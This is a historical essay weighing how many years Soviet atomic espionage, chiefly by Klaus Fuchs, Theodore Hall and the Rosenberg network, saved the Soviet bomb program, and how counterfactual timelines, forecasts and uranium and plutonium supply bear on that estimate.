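# How much atomic espionage accelerated the Soviet bomb program

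## The Soviet bomb project and what "years saved" means

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on 29 August 1949 near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, becoming the second country to have such a weapon, four years after the United States. The bomb closely followed the design of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that American forces dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945. Soviet designers could follow it because spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program in which Britain and Canada took part, had described it to Moscow. Few dispute that the spying helped. Writers usually express the help as a number of years saved, meaning the gap between the 1949 test and the date when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without espionage. Any estimate of that date depends on assumptions about how the project would have gone, and making sensible assumptions requires knowing what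 a bomb project involves.

### Two materials and two kinds of bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount of material that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass.

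Most of the uranium found in nature cannot be used in a bomb because only one isotope, uranium-235, can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945. A government can therefore obtain fissile material, meaning material that can sustain such a reaction, in two ways. It can build plants that separate the uranium-235 from the rest, which yields highly enriched uranium. Or it can run natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically.

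The choice of material determines which bomb design will work. With enriched uranium, designers can use a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. This method fails with plutonium because some of its nuclei split spontaneously, and their neutrons start the reaction before the two pieces have come together properly, so the bomb fizzles. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, described this problem and its solution, implosion, in a memorandum of April 1945 (Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*). In implosion, conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium to a higher density, at which it explodes. Groves thought implosion was harder than the gun method but would probably prove better in the end.

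*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, lists the minimum a country must do to build an atomic bomb: find uranium, build an industry that turns it into fissile material, and design a weapon. These tasks overlap in time, so help with one brings the first test forward only if the others are not holding it up.

### From a small laboratory to a test

Soviet physicists started on the problem without any help from spies. The Leningrad physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked from 1939 on the conditions for a chain reaction, and a Soviet journal openly published their review of the subject, *Деление и цепной распад урана* ("Fission and Chain Decay of Uranium"), in August 1940 (Zeldovich and Khariton, 1940). They then estimated that the critical mass for a bomb would be kilograms, not tons. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, said in *David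 Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that they relied on an open paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. The same paper was a basis for the secret memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch that prompted the British government to consider a bomb. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the Soviet work before the estimate was published. It also delayed the second half of another fission article by the two men, *The mechanism of nuclear fission (Part II)* (Zel'dovich and Khariton, 1983), for more than forty years.

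In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which a British committee had concluded in July that an atomic bomb was feasible. For months nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was disinformation. Stalin did not sign a directive until 28 September 1942. This directive, the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942), ordered a feasibility study and provided for some laboratory equipment. It required the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

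Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, struggled to find people and uranium in a country at war. Two years on, Kurchatov (1944) complained in a letter to Beria that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" and contrasted it with the colossal effort abroad. In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had roughly a thousand people, perhaps fewer.

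The Soviet bomb project expanded greatly after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria, with authority over research, uranium mining at home and abroad, the new industry and the bomb itself. Outside bodies had no right to ask about its work. The same edict told Beria to organize more foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and the uranium industry, so spying was part of the crash program from its first day. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cited to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, more than 600,000 people were working for the project in some capacity, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

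In April 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) set up a weapon design bureau, KB-11, the Soviet counterpart of the American laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Two months later, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) required KB-11 to have RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948. The project missed that date by twenty months. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, almost exactly four years after Enrico Fermi's in Chicago, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The production reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, started in June 1948 and produced the plutonium for the bomb tested in August 1949.

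### Acceleration, and compared with what

Acceleration, as the word will serve here, is a difference between two dates:

acceleration = date of the first Soviet test without the spying − 29 August 1949

If Soviet scientists working without stolen information would have tested their first bomb in August 1951, two years after the actual test, then espionage saved two years. If they would have tested on the same day anyway, because they were waiting for something the spies could not supply, it saved no time, however good the stolen papers were. The date of a test without espionage is part of a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had one thing been different. No archive records that date, so two historians can agree about every document and still disagree about how much time espionage saved.

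They may also be answering different questions, because "without the spying" can mean at least two things. One is no spying at all from 1941 on. In that case the MAUD report never reaches Moscow, and it is doubtful that Stalin would have ordered any work on uranium in the middle of the war. The physicist Georgii Flerov did write to him in April 1942 to urge a nuclear program, but the reviewer in The New York Review of Books was not sure that the letter alone would have persuaded him. Stalin also had reports of German work on uranium, but those came from intelligence too, so anyone building this counterfactual has to decide whether to exclude them. Without the wartime laboratory, the program would have lost less than the almost three years between the 1942 directive and the crash program, because the laboratory was small and short of uranium during that time. Still, Kurchatov had been designing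 his reactor since 1943, and a team that began only after Hiroshima would have had to do that work first.

The other version removes only the material from Los Alamos. Kurchatov keeps his laboratory, his early start and the British reports, but loses the warning that spontaneous fission rules out a plutonium gun and the description of the implosion bomb. The question narrows to how long Khariton's designers would have needed to discover and solve the problem, and whether the plutonium would have been ready before they finished. Since this version takes away less, the acceleration should be no larger than in the first, and could well be smaller. Estimates of the years saved are therefore hard to compare unless we know which version each one uses.

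Some Soviet advantages did not depend on espionage. The world learned at Hiroshima that an atomic bomb works. American and British leaders had committed themselves on the basis of calculations and laboratory results, whereas Stalin could commit a ruined country's resources knowing that a bomb could be built. The CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, called the advantage of that certainty "incalculable".

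A scenario without espionage would also include the Smyth Report. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it for the US government, and Princeton University Press published it as a book, so Soviet scientists could get it without spies. It covered the basic physics and the American routes to fissile material but left out implosion, for which there was no public substitute. Where spies delivered information that was also in the report, they saved at most the time between their delivery and the report's release in August 1945, plus any time saved by their extra detail. The scenario would also include the uranium and specialists that Soviet teams took from occupied Germany, since capture is not espionage.

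With all this in place, the Soviet Union would still have built a bomb without espionage. Holloway thinks its physicists could have gone ahead, but more slowly.

### Why American forecasts do not supply the missing date

American predictions made before the test seem to offer a ready-made counterfactual. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum of 6 July from the agency's director to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test took place almost four years before the most probable date. The table lists this estimate with several other forecasts that Gordin collected.

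| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 6 years | 2 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | about 2 years too late |
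| CIA, earliest date | July 1948 | mid-1950 | about 10 months too late |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948 | mid-1953 | almost 4 years too late |

The gap could be read as the spies' contribution, because the forecasters did not account for espionage. Gordin observes that the penetration of the Manhattan Project was itself a secret and that nobody explicitly allowed for it; even Groves, who knew most about it, seems not to have considered it. Steury found that the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. On that reading, the Soviets would have had a bomb by mid-1953 without espionage.

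But the analysts were wrong about much else. They based their timetable on the American project and their estimate of Soviet uranium on prewar geology. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported huge shipments of purified calcium, which is used in making uranium metal. The quantities suggested production of as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts recognized this but dismissed it because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet reserves. They were also looking for the wrong kind of reactor. In comments on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department noted that there was firm evidence of a Soviet heavy-water program, which by itself could not yield a bomb before mid-1951, but not even rumors of reactor-grade graphite. The reactor that made the plutonium for the test used graphite, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet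 Heavy Water Project*. These mistakes, which Soviet espionage did not cause, widened the gap.

In Gordin's view, Groves's main omission was Stalin. Groves had good reason to expect trouble with uranium, heavy industry and the competing needs of a hungry population, and these did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But he did not allow for a ruler who could force an entire economy toward the bomb at the expense of civilians, and strip factories from occupied countries, without facing unrest at home. Groves had told Congress that whether the Soviets took 5 years or 20 would depend on how "all-out" their effort was. It was as all-out as any government could make it, so the fair comparison is with his 5-year estimate, which the Soviets beat by about fourteen months. That gap reflects his low opinion of Soviet engineers as well as the spying.

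Most forecasters never made clear what "having the bomb" meant, which Gordin calls the problem of specification. It could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device, or holding a stockpile with aircraft to deliver it. In June 1945 the officials advising on the bomb's use believed that the United States led by three to ten years, but according to *The Manhattan Project* they were talking about production facilities. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum gives two dates by which the Soviets might have "completed" a bomb, and a September memorandum that Gordin quotes gives the same two dates by which they would have "exploded" one. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and they had quite different reasons for choosing that number. If a forecast was about something other than a test, the gap between its date and the date of the Soviet test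 does not measure time saved.

The gap between a forecast in the table and the actual date of the Soviet test does not measure how much the spies helped. If it did, Vandenberg's guess would imply that they delayed the bomb by twenty months. So would the June 1946 schedule, which Kurchatov and his colleagues proposed themselves when they already had stolen information.

Comparing how long the two countries took also fails to show how many years espionage saved. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books counted four years from the start of the Soviet crash program to the test, about as long as the Manhattan Project needed. Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, count from the discovery of fission, which gives six and a half years for the Americans and ten and a half for the Soviets. Both counts combine the time saved by espionage with the time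 lost to war damage and the uranium shortage.

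## What each spy delivered and how much of it was new

Stolen information could save time only if it was new to the people building the bomb, and some of it was not.

The evidence about the spies is uneven. In the late 1940s, American codebreakers in a project called Venona began to read wartime cables between Moscow and its intelligence stations in the United States. Confessions and trials followed in 1950 and 1951, and some Russian files became public in the 1990s. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the civilian intelligence service, which changed its name several times and is usually called the KGB. The historian John Earl Haynes said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, that we know almost nothing about the GRU, the rival military service. The best documents for judging what was new are the memoranda Kurchatov wrote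 as he read the material. Some of his praise may be politeness, because he was writing to officials who controlled his budget, but he also told them when he was unconvinced.

### The MAUD report and Kurchatov's first reading

The first report came in September 1941, when an agent in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October. The agent was probably John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the British establishment. He was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister whose committee supervised the atomic work, so he saw the reports that came to Hankey's office. Holloway and Haynes both name him without reservation, but some doubt remains because Cairncross admitted passing other secrets and denied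 passing this one.

Late in 1941 the KGB's New York station forwarded gossip from a communist doctor. A physicist at Columbia University had told him that Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was about to visit London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. Neither the doctor nor the officers understood what this meant. But Cairncross reported from London that Urey was coming, so Moscow had two independent sources for the visit. A few months later Moscow ordered the New York station to make uranium a leading priority.

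The physics in the MAUD report was only partly new to Soviet physicists. Zeldovich and Khariton had made an unpublished estimate of the critical mass that was almost the same as the British figure. But they did not have the British research on fast neutrons, the proposed method for separating uranium-235, or the forecast that a bomb might take only a few years. They also could not have known that such calculations had persuaded a government at war to pay for the work.

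Kurchatov saw the report only in October or November 1942, a year after it arrived. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had clearly written the report, according to Holloway's paraphrase in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In March 1943 Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, the commissar overseeing the uranium work, that the intelligence let his laboratory "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", in the translation printed in Carnegie Quarterly.

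He thought some conclusions on important points were dubious or poorly supported. He was also surprised that Western physicists preferred gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, over centrifuges.

A second letter to Pervukhin, dated 22 March 1943, shows how hard it can be to say who deserves credit for an idea. Kurchatov had noticed fragmentary remarks in the intelligence suggesting that a reactor might produce a substitute for uranium-235 as bomb material. Much of the relevant science was already public, and he worked out from American papers on elements heavier than uranium in the open journal *Physical Review* that one of these elements, now called plutonium, might serve.

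For the next year or so most of Moscow's information about the American project came through Britain. The KGB had almost no success in the United States before 1944. The GRU did recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked on the project at Columbia and then in Chicago. After the FBI saw him meeting a Soviet officer, the Army activated his reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. It is unclear what he had delivered before the posting.

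### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined Peierls in Birmingham to work on the British bomb project, and soon afterwards he offered to spy for the GRU. He moved to New York with a British team in late 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion, and now reported to the KGB through his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold. From August 1944 he was in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he specialized in the mathematics of implosion and understood more of the bomb than any other known spy.

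Whatever Fuchs learned in his first half-year at Los Alamos reached the Soviet Union only after the KGB found him again early in 1945. Gold had missed some meetings in New York, Fuchs had then missed others, and for months the KGB did not know that he had gone to New Mexico. It regained contact when he visited his sister in Massachusetts.

The material he then delivered included a warning about spontaneous fission in plutonium, the clearest case of new information from any of the spies. Los Alamos had spent more than a year planning a plutonium gun before its physicists measured the first samples of reactor-made plutonium in 1944 and found so much spontaneous fission that they had to abandon the gun. Soviet physicists could not have made that measurement because they had no reactor yet, and so no reactor-made plutonium. They expected plutonium to be fissile but did not know its nuclear properties,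 and Holloway writes that the warning was "totally new to them".

Fuchs also explained the remedy, implosion. Kurchatov's memoranda from March and April 1945 show that implosion was new to him as well, and that he quickly came to prefer it to the gun. In June 1945 Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos was about to test, with a sketch, its components and the important measurements. Khariton, the Soviet chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy this design, which was that of Fat Man, because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. His account is direct evidence that the design was used, whereas historians have to argue about whether most other stolen secrets were.

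The evidence about Fuchs is unusually good because it comes from people who had no chance to agree on a story. Venona cables described a scientist who had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, which fitted few people. Fuchs confessed to British investigators in January 1950, Gold confessed a few months later, and Kurchatov's memoranda became public decades after that. Fuchs did not confess everything, and Haynes believes he was least forthcoming about his spying in England after the war. That matters less here because the Soviet designers already had the description they copied.

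Some of the intelligence he gave Moscow had no effect on the date of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, though it could be very valuable to the Soviet leadership. He reported how few bombs the Americans had, which helped Stalin judge how much he had to fear from them, and in 1948 he passed on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

### Theodore Hall

Hall had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he too worked on the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he tried to contact Soviet intelligence and had some trouble finding anyone who would put him in touch. The officers who finally met him told Moscow about his approach in a November 1944 cable that gave his real name. His college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect information, and a courier named Lona Cohen made a later one.

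Hall was in touch with the KGB while it was still searching for Fuchs, so his account of implosion may well have arrived first. If it did, Hall's report of implosion was new, and Fuchs confirmed it and explained it in much greater depth. If not, Hall confirmed what Fuchs had already reported. The ranking of the two men therefore depends partly on whose account the couriers delivered first.

Hall was never tried, so no court tested any of this. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done, but he had used a different courier from the other Los Alamos spies, so Gold could not testify against him. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, describes the interviews Hall gave in his seventies as admitting without quite confessing, and is suspicious of his explanation that he had acted to preserve a balance of power. The evidence that Hall spied comes from the cables and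 does not depend on his account of his motives.

### David Greenglass and the Rosenbergs

Greenglass was an Army sergeant who had dropped out of engineering school and become a machinist. The Army happened to post him to Los Alamos, where he worked on molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward in an implosion bomb. His brother-in-law in New York, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large network that stole industrial and military technology. Rosenberg recruited Greenglass in late 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth.

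Greenglass said he made three deliveries (Kobrick 2013, *The Rosenberg Trial*). In January 1945 he gave Rosenberg sketches of lens molds. In June he gave material to Gold, whom the KGB had sent on from a meeting with Fuchs because it had nobody else available. In September he gave Rosenberg several pages of notes and sketches about the bomb itself, but Fuchs had given the Soviets a far better description about three months earlier. The January sketches are more likely to have been new, since the KGB was only then getting back in touch with Fuchs. But Greenglass was a machinist who drew the parts he worked on and could not explain the physics behind them.

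Our knowledge of these deliveries depends heavily on Greenglass, who lied in court about his sister's role. In March 1951 he and Ruth testified that his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, had typed up the September notes. Kobrick calls this "almost certainly false": neither of them had mentioned the typing in their first confessions, and Greenglass later admitted that he had backed his wife's story to protect her. The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute in Washington, published his grand jury testimony, in which he said he had never spoken to his sister about the spying. The lie was disastrous for Ethel, but it concerned who prepared the notes, and Gold independently confirmed the June meeting.

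When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs to death on 5 April 1951, he told them that they had put the bomb in Russian hands "years before our best scientists predicted Russia would perfect the bomb". He also held them responsible for the Korean War. He mistook the gap between the scientists' forecast and the Soviet test for time saved by spies, and he attributed to the Rosenbergs help that came mostly from Fuchs, who was already in a British prison. The jury had made no such finding. The charge was conspiracy, so the prosecution did not have to prove that any secret reached Moscow or that it was useful there. The Rosenbergs' lawyer made the sketches look more important than they were when he asked the judge to impound them and clear the court. Many observers took this request as a sign that the sketches contained the secret of the bomb.

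Groves took almost the opposite view. In April 1954, at the closed hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that the data passed in the Rosenberg case was "of minor value". The government published an edited transcript that year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* reports that the whole text was eventually released. Groves added that he would never say this publicly, because he thought the Rosenbergs deserved to hang and did not want people to think they had done little damage. He probably meant what he said, since he volunteered an opinion he wanted kept private. But he had been responsible for keeping the secrets, which gave him some reason to make the loss look small, and he could not know which facts Kurchatov lacked in 1945.

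Groves seems to me much closer to the truth than Kaufman about what Greenglass himself added. Neither of them knew about Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Julius Rosenberg had also recruited. McNutt worked in New York for Kellex, the contractor designing the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Haynes calls him the KGB's first really active American source on the project. Both Kellex and the KGB wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused, partly because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. Any fair account of what the Rosenberg network delivered has to include him, although his information was about enriched uranium and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

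### Koval, Seborer and the sources nobody has identified

George Koval was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents in the early 1930s, took a degree in Moscow and returned as a GRU agent. Historians can document this, as well as his wartime postings. The US Army drafted him, sent him for technical training and assigned him to radiation safety, first at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio that handled polonium. The content of his reports is far less certain. When President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award in 2007, Russian accounts credited him with information about the polonium device that supplied the first neutrons in the Soviet bomb. The claim may be true, but it comes from a government celebrating its own agent, and the GRU has not opened the files that would settle it. Haynes is unsure how much of the Koval story is reliable.

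In that 2017 interview Haynes counted three Soviet sources at Los Alamos. Two years later he and the historian Harvey Klehr identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, from FBI files. Seborer was an Army technician with an engineering background who came from a family of communists, worked at the laboratory from 1944 to 1946, and moved to the Soviet bloc in the early 1950s. An FBI informant heard that he had given the Soviets the formula for the atomic bomb, but this is hearsay, and nobody has published any report he delivered to the Soviets. His work on the electrical side of the firing system suggests what he could have passed on, but it is conjecture that he did so or that the information was new to Moscow.

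There may have been other spies. The Venona cables contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person, and writers have argued for decades about a supposed Los Alamos spy called Perseus. Wellerstein notes that Perseus may have been real, a mistranslation or a hoax.

### Why the contributions cannot be added up

Hall and Greenglass added little new information compared with Fuchs, but where their reports repeated his, they could help the KGB a great deal in judging whether he was telling the truth. Fuchs might have been exaggerating or working for the British, and Beria suspected a plant.

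Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet analyst thinks Fuchs's account of implosion is as likely to be planted as genuine. Suppose also that Hall's account would match it nine times out of ten if Fuchs's were genuine, but only one time in ten if it were planted. If the two match, the chance that Fuchs's account was planted falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, even though Hall has added no new fact about the bomb. If Greenglass's sketches also match, with the same odds, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Greenglass contributes much less than Hall only because his sketches arrived third, and he would have contributed more than Hall if they had arrived second.

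Agreement between the spies was good evidence only so far as they were independent. Hall had volunteered and used his own couriers, so his reports and Fuchs's were less likely to come from a single deception. Fuchs and Greenglass shared Gold as a courier, so their agreement was worth somewhat less. All three worked in the same laboratory and could repeat its mistakes. In July 1945 Soviet intelligence sent Beria a summary, based on several agents, predicting a test on 10 July with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July and was several times as powerful. The agents had not lied about the yield, as many of the physicists at Los Alamos expected an explosion of about that size.

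Even with complete files, we could not say how many years each spy saved. Suppose that the warning about plutonium and the account of implosion together saved two years. If Kurchatov would have acted on either Fuchs's word or Hall's, removing just one of them would not have delayed the bomb, so each man's separate contribution is zero even though together they saved two years. If Kurchatov would not have trusted implosion without hearing of it from both, removing either man would have delayed the bomb by the full two years, and their separate contributions add up to four.

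## Which steps the stolen information shortened

Almost all the stolen material went first to Kurchatov, who needed special permission to pass parts of it to anyone else. In a memorandum of 3 July 1943 he counted 237 reports on American work, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a history based on Russian publications of the 1990s. Sixty-one of them dealt with reactors, 55 with the chemistry of uranium, including how to make the pure metal, and 47 with two ways of separating uranium-235. Only ten were about developing a bomb. At that stage the intelligence could help him mainly with fissile material, and the description of Fat Man did not arrive for another two years.

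Kurchatov used the reports to decide which lines of research to pursue, but he could not tell his staff why. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that many of them believed another group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov acquired a reputation for scientific intuition that often rested on the intelligence reports. Most of his staff did not learn the truth until around 1990. This secrecy limited how much time the reports could save. Kurchatov could point a physicist toward a method he knew had worked in America, but he could not hand over the American result, so the physicist still had to derive it.

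### Checking the stolen design

The other reason for repeating the work was that Beria trusted his own scientists hardly more than he trusted the spies. When Kurchatov started the experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure that it was running. On a visit to the plutonium works, he asked whether the metal he saw was really plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it, and Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool.

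Kurchatov also worried that the intelligence might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet science. Khariton's team had sketches of the American bomb but not all the calculations behind it. In *INTERVIEW / Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton, then 89, told the journalist Andrew Higgins that they had "to do all the sums ourselves, to make sure it was not disinformation". They also had to do the experiments themselves, and KB-11 set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing RDS-1, according to Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*. Chernyshev works at KB-11's successor laboratory, which has an interest in stressing its own people's work, but Khariton, who readily credited the spies, gave much the same account.

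Shamberg adds that the Soviet designers had a description of the nuclear charge but no information on how to detonate it. This claim is hard to reconcile with Greenglass's sketches of lens molds, although a machinist's rough sketches may not have been much use.

Checking a design is quicker than inventing one. Khariton's team did not have to spend months on ideas that would fail, as Los Alamos had on its plutonium gun. The stolen design saved them the time they would have needed to find a working one, minus the time they spent checking it. We know roughly how long the checking took, but not how long the search would have taken.

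### Copying Fat Man

When the description of the American bomb arrived in 1945, Soviet physicists were already working on a design of their own. Khariton recalled that they argued over which to use and were reluctant to drop theirs. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki settled the argument in favor of the American design, which had been shown to work, at a time when relations with the United States were getting worse. Stalin and his aides also doubted that Soviet designers could produce an original bomb. The designers had their own reason to be cautious, because they expected prison or worse if the first test failed.

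Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists on Beria's Special Committee, disagreed. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the project was merely trying everything the Americans had done instead of finding its own way. "We forget that the American way is very long and expensive," he added, in the translation Higgins quotes. In the same letter he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score. Kapitsa left the committee in December and lost the directorship of his institute the following August.

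If Kapitsa was right, the stolen information may have slowed the project by tying it to American methods. The second Soviet bomb, RDS-2, gives him some support. It weighed about half as much as RDS-1 and was about twice as powerful, so Soviet designers could clearly improve on the American design. They began experiments on RDS-2 in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four of them reported that calculations and experiments showed it was superior. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, wrote that the decision to copy Fat Man had forced them to slow this work. Without RDS-1 to build, they might have had RDS-2 ready before September 1951, when they tested it.

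Copying the American design delayed the first Soviet test only if Soviet designers could have had their own design, RDS-2, ready before August 1949, and they had begun experiments on it only in 1948. They also had a large advantage in designing it, because they already knew from Fuchs that they needed implosion and had learned a great deal from building RDS-1. RDS-2 shows how well they could design an implosion bomb, but not when they would have turned to implosion on their own.

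Sources disagree about what RDS-2 contained. Shamberg describes it as an enriched-uranium bomb, but Chernyshev writes that the first bomb to use enriched uranium was RDS-3, which KB-11 also tested in 1951. The confusion may come from the name, because in 1946 "RDS-2" had meant a planned gun-type uranium bomb.

### Uranium and plutonium

Espionage could not supply the tons of uranium the program needed. Soviet mines produced about 2 tons of uranium concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, and donkeys carried some of the ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs. Kurchatov's experimental reactor alone needed about 50 tons of uranium. Chernyshev concludes that starting a crash program earlier would hardly have helped, because the country lacked the raw material.

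The first large quantity of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, who led the work on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov said this find saved a year on the first reactor. Chernyshev quotes the same remark as "several years". Both versions depend on Khariton's memory, so it is better to test them against what Kurchatov wrote early in 1946. He wrote that until May 1945 he had only 7 tons of oxide and no hope before 1948 of getting the 100 tons he needed. Since the reactor started in December 1946, a saving of a year or slightly more seems about right.

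The production reactor needed another 150 tons. By then most of the uranium came from Eastern Europe, which supplied 209 tons in 1947 and 447 tons in 1948, compared with 66 and 136 tons from the Central Asian mines. The uranium and graphite were also difficult to make pure enough. The German chemist Nikolaus Riehl helped produce sufficiently pure uranium metal, and the Moscow factory that made the graphite had to replace all its equipment.

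Holloway puts the Soviet bomb program's workforce in 1951 at more than 600,000, including miners and builders. Chernyshev gives only 63,208 for the same year, which must leave out most of the miners and builders. About 45,000 people worked on building the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948, and the Central Asian mining enterprise employed more than 18,000 by the beginning of 1950.

The production reactor reached full power in June 1948 and then broke down repeatedly. Holloway said in his interview that the engineers had to close it for a year, but Shamberg dates the shutdown from January to the end of March 1949. Shamberg's dates fit the other evidence much better. A year's closure would have left almost no time to make the plutonium, since the bomb test came only fourteen months after the reactor started. The chemical plant received its first irradiated uranium in December 1948 and delivered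 its first plutonium in February 1949. The metal works produced a first small piece of plutonium metal in April and finished the bomb's parts at the beginning of August.

Plutonium stayed scarce after the test. Khariton suggested to Higgins that the shortage left Moscow without a bomb until 1951. He may have exaggerated, since KB-11 made its first production copies of RDS-1 in 1950 and stored them in pieces, according to Shamberg.

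These difficulties explain much of the delay from 1947, Kurchatov's original target, to 1949, but not all of it. The designers at KB-11 were also late, even though they had a description of a bomb that worked. In February 1948 the government moved the deadline for RDS-1 to 1 March 1949 because KB-11 had not finished the bomb's main components on time. In its decree, the government blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties.

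### The critical path

A country can test a bomb only when it has both the fissile material and a design to put it in. In the simplest model of the project, therefore:

date of first test = date the material is ready or date the design is ready, whichever is later

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that determines when it finishes. Saving time on any other step does not bring the finish forward. If the plutonium will not be ready until August, completing the bomb's design in January instead of June does not make the bomb ready sooner.

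The table shows what this means for the effect of the spying. The dates without spying are invented for illustration. All three cases use the same actual history, in which the material was ready in mid-1949 and the test followed at once.

| Illustration | Material ready without spying | Design ready without spying | First test without spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design ready in time anyway | mid-1949 | by mid-1949 | mid-1949 | none |
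| Late design | mid-1949 | early 1951 | early 1951 | about 1½ years |
| Late material, later design | mid-1950 | mid-1951 | mid-1951 | 2 years |

If Soviet designers would have been ready by mid-1949 without espionage, the spies may have spared them a great deal of work but did not speed up the bomb, because the plutonium was not available any earlier. If the design would have taken until early 1951, the spies saved about a year and a half.

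In the last row, the spies saved a total of two years rather than three, because the delays in material and design would have overlapped. Without the spies, the plutonium would have been ready a year later, in mid-1950, and the design two years later, in mid-1951.

### What would have held up the test

With the spies' help, KB-11 had solved all the design problems by January 1949, according to Shamberg, about seven months before the plutonium parts were ready. If those dates are right, the designers could have finished up to seven months later without delaying the test. According to several publications Shamberg cites, copying the American design saved a year of work. If so, copying brought the test forward by only about five months, because the plutonium wasn't ready for the other seven. That estimate may be too low, because KB-11 ran an extensive program of trials from January to August.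 If it needed all that time, copying brought the test forward by the full year.

A year's delay seems plausible if the designers had lacked only the blueprint and already known that they had to use implosion. Without the warning about spontaneous fission, the delay would have been longer. Soviet physicists could not have found the problem before around 1947, when they extracted their first milligrams of reactor-made plutonium. They would probably have thought to look for it, because Kurchatov's team now included Flerov, who had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940.

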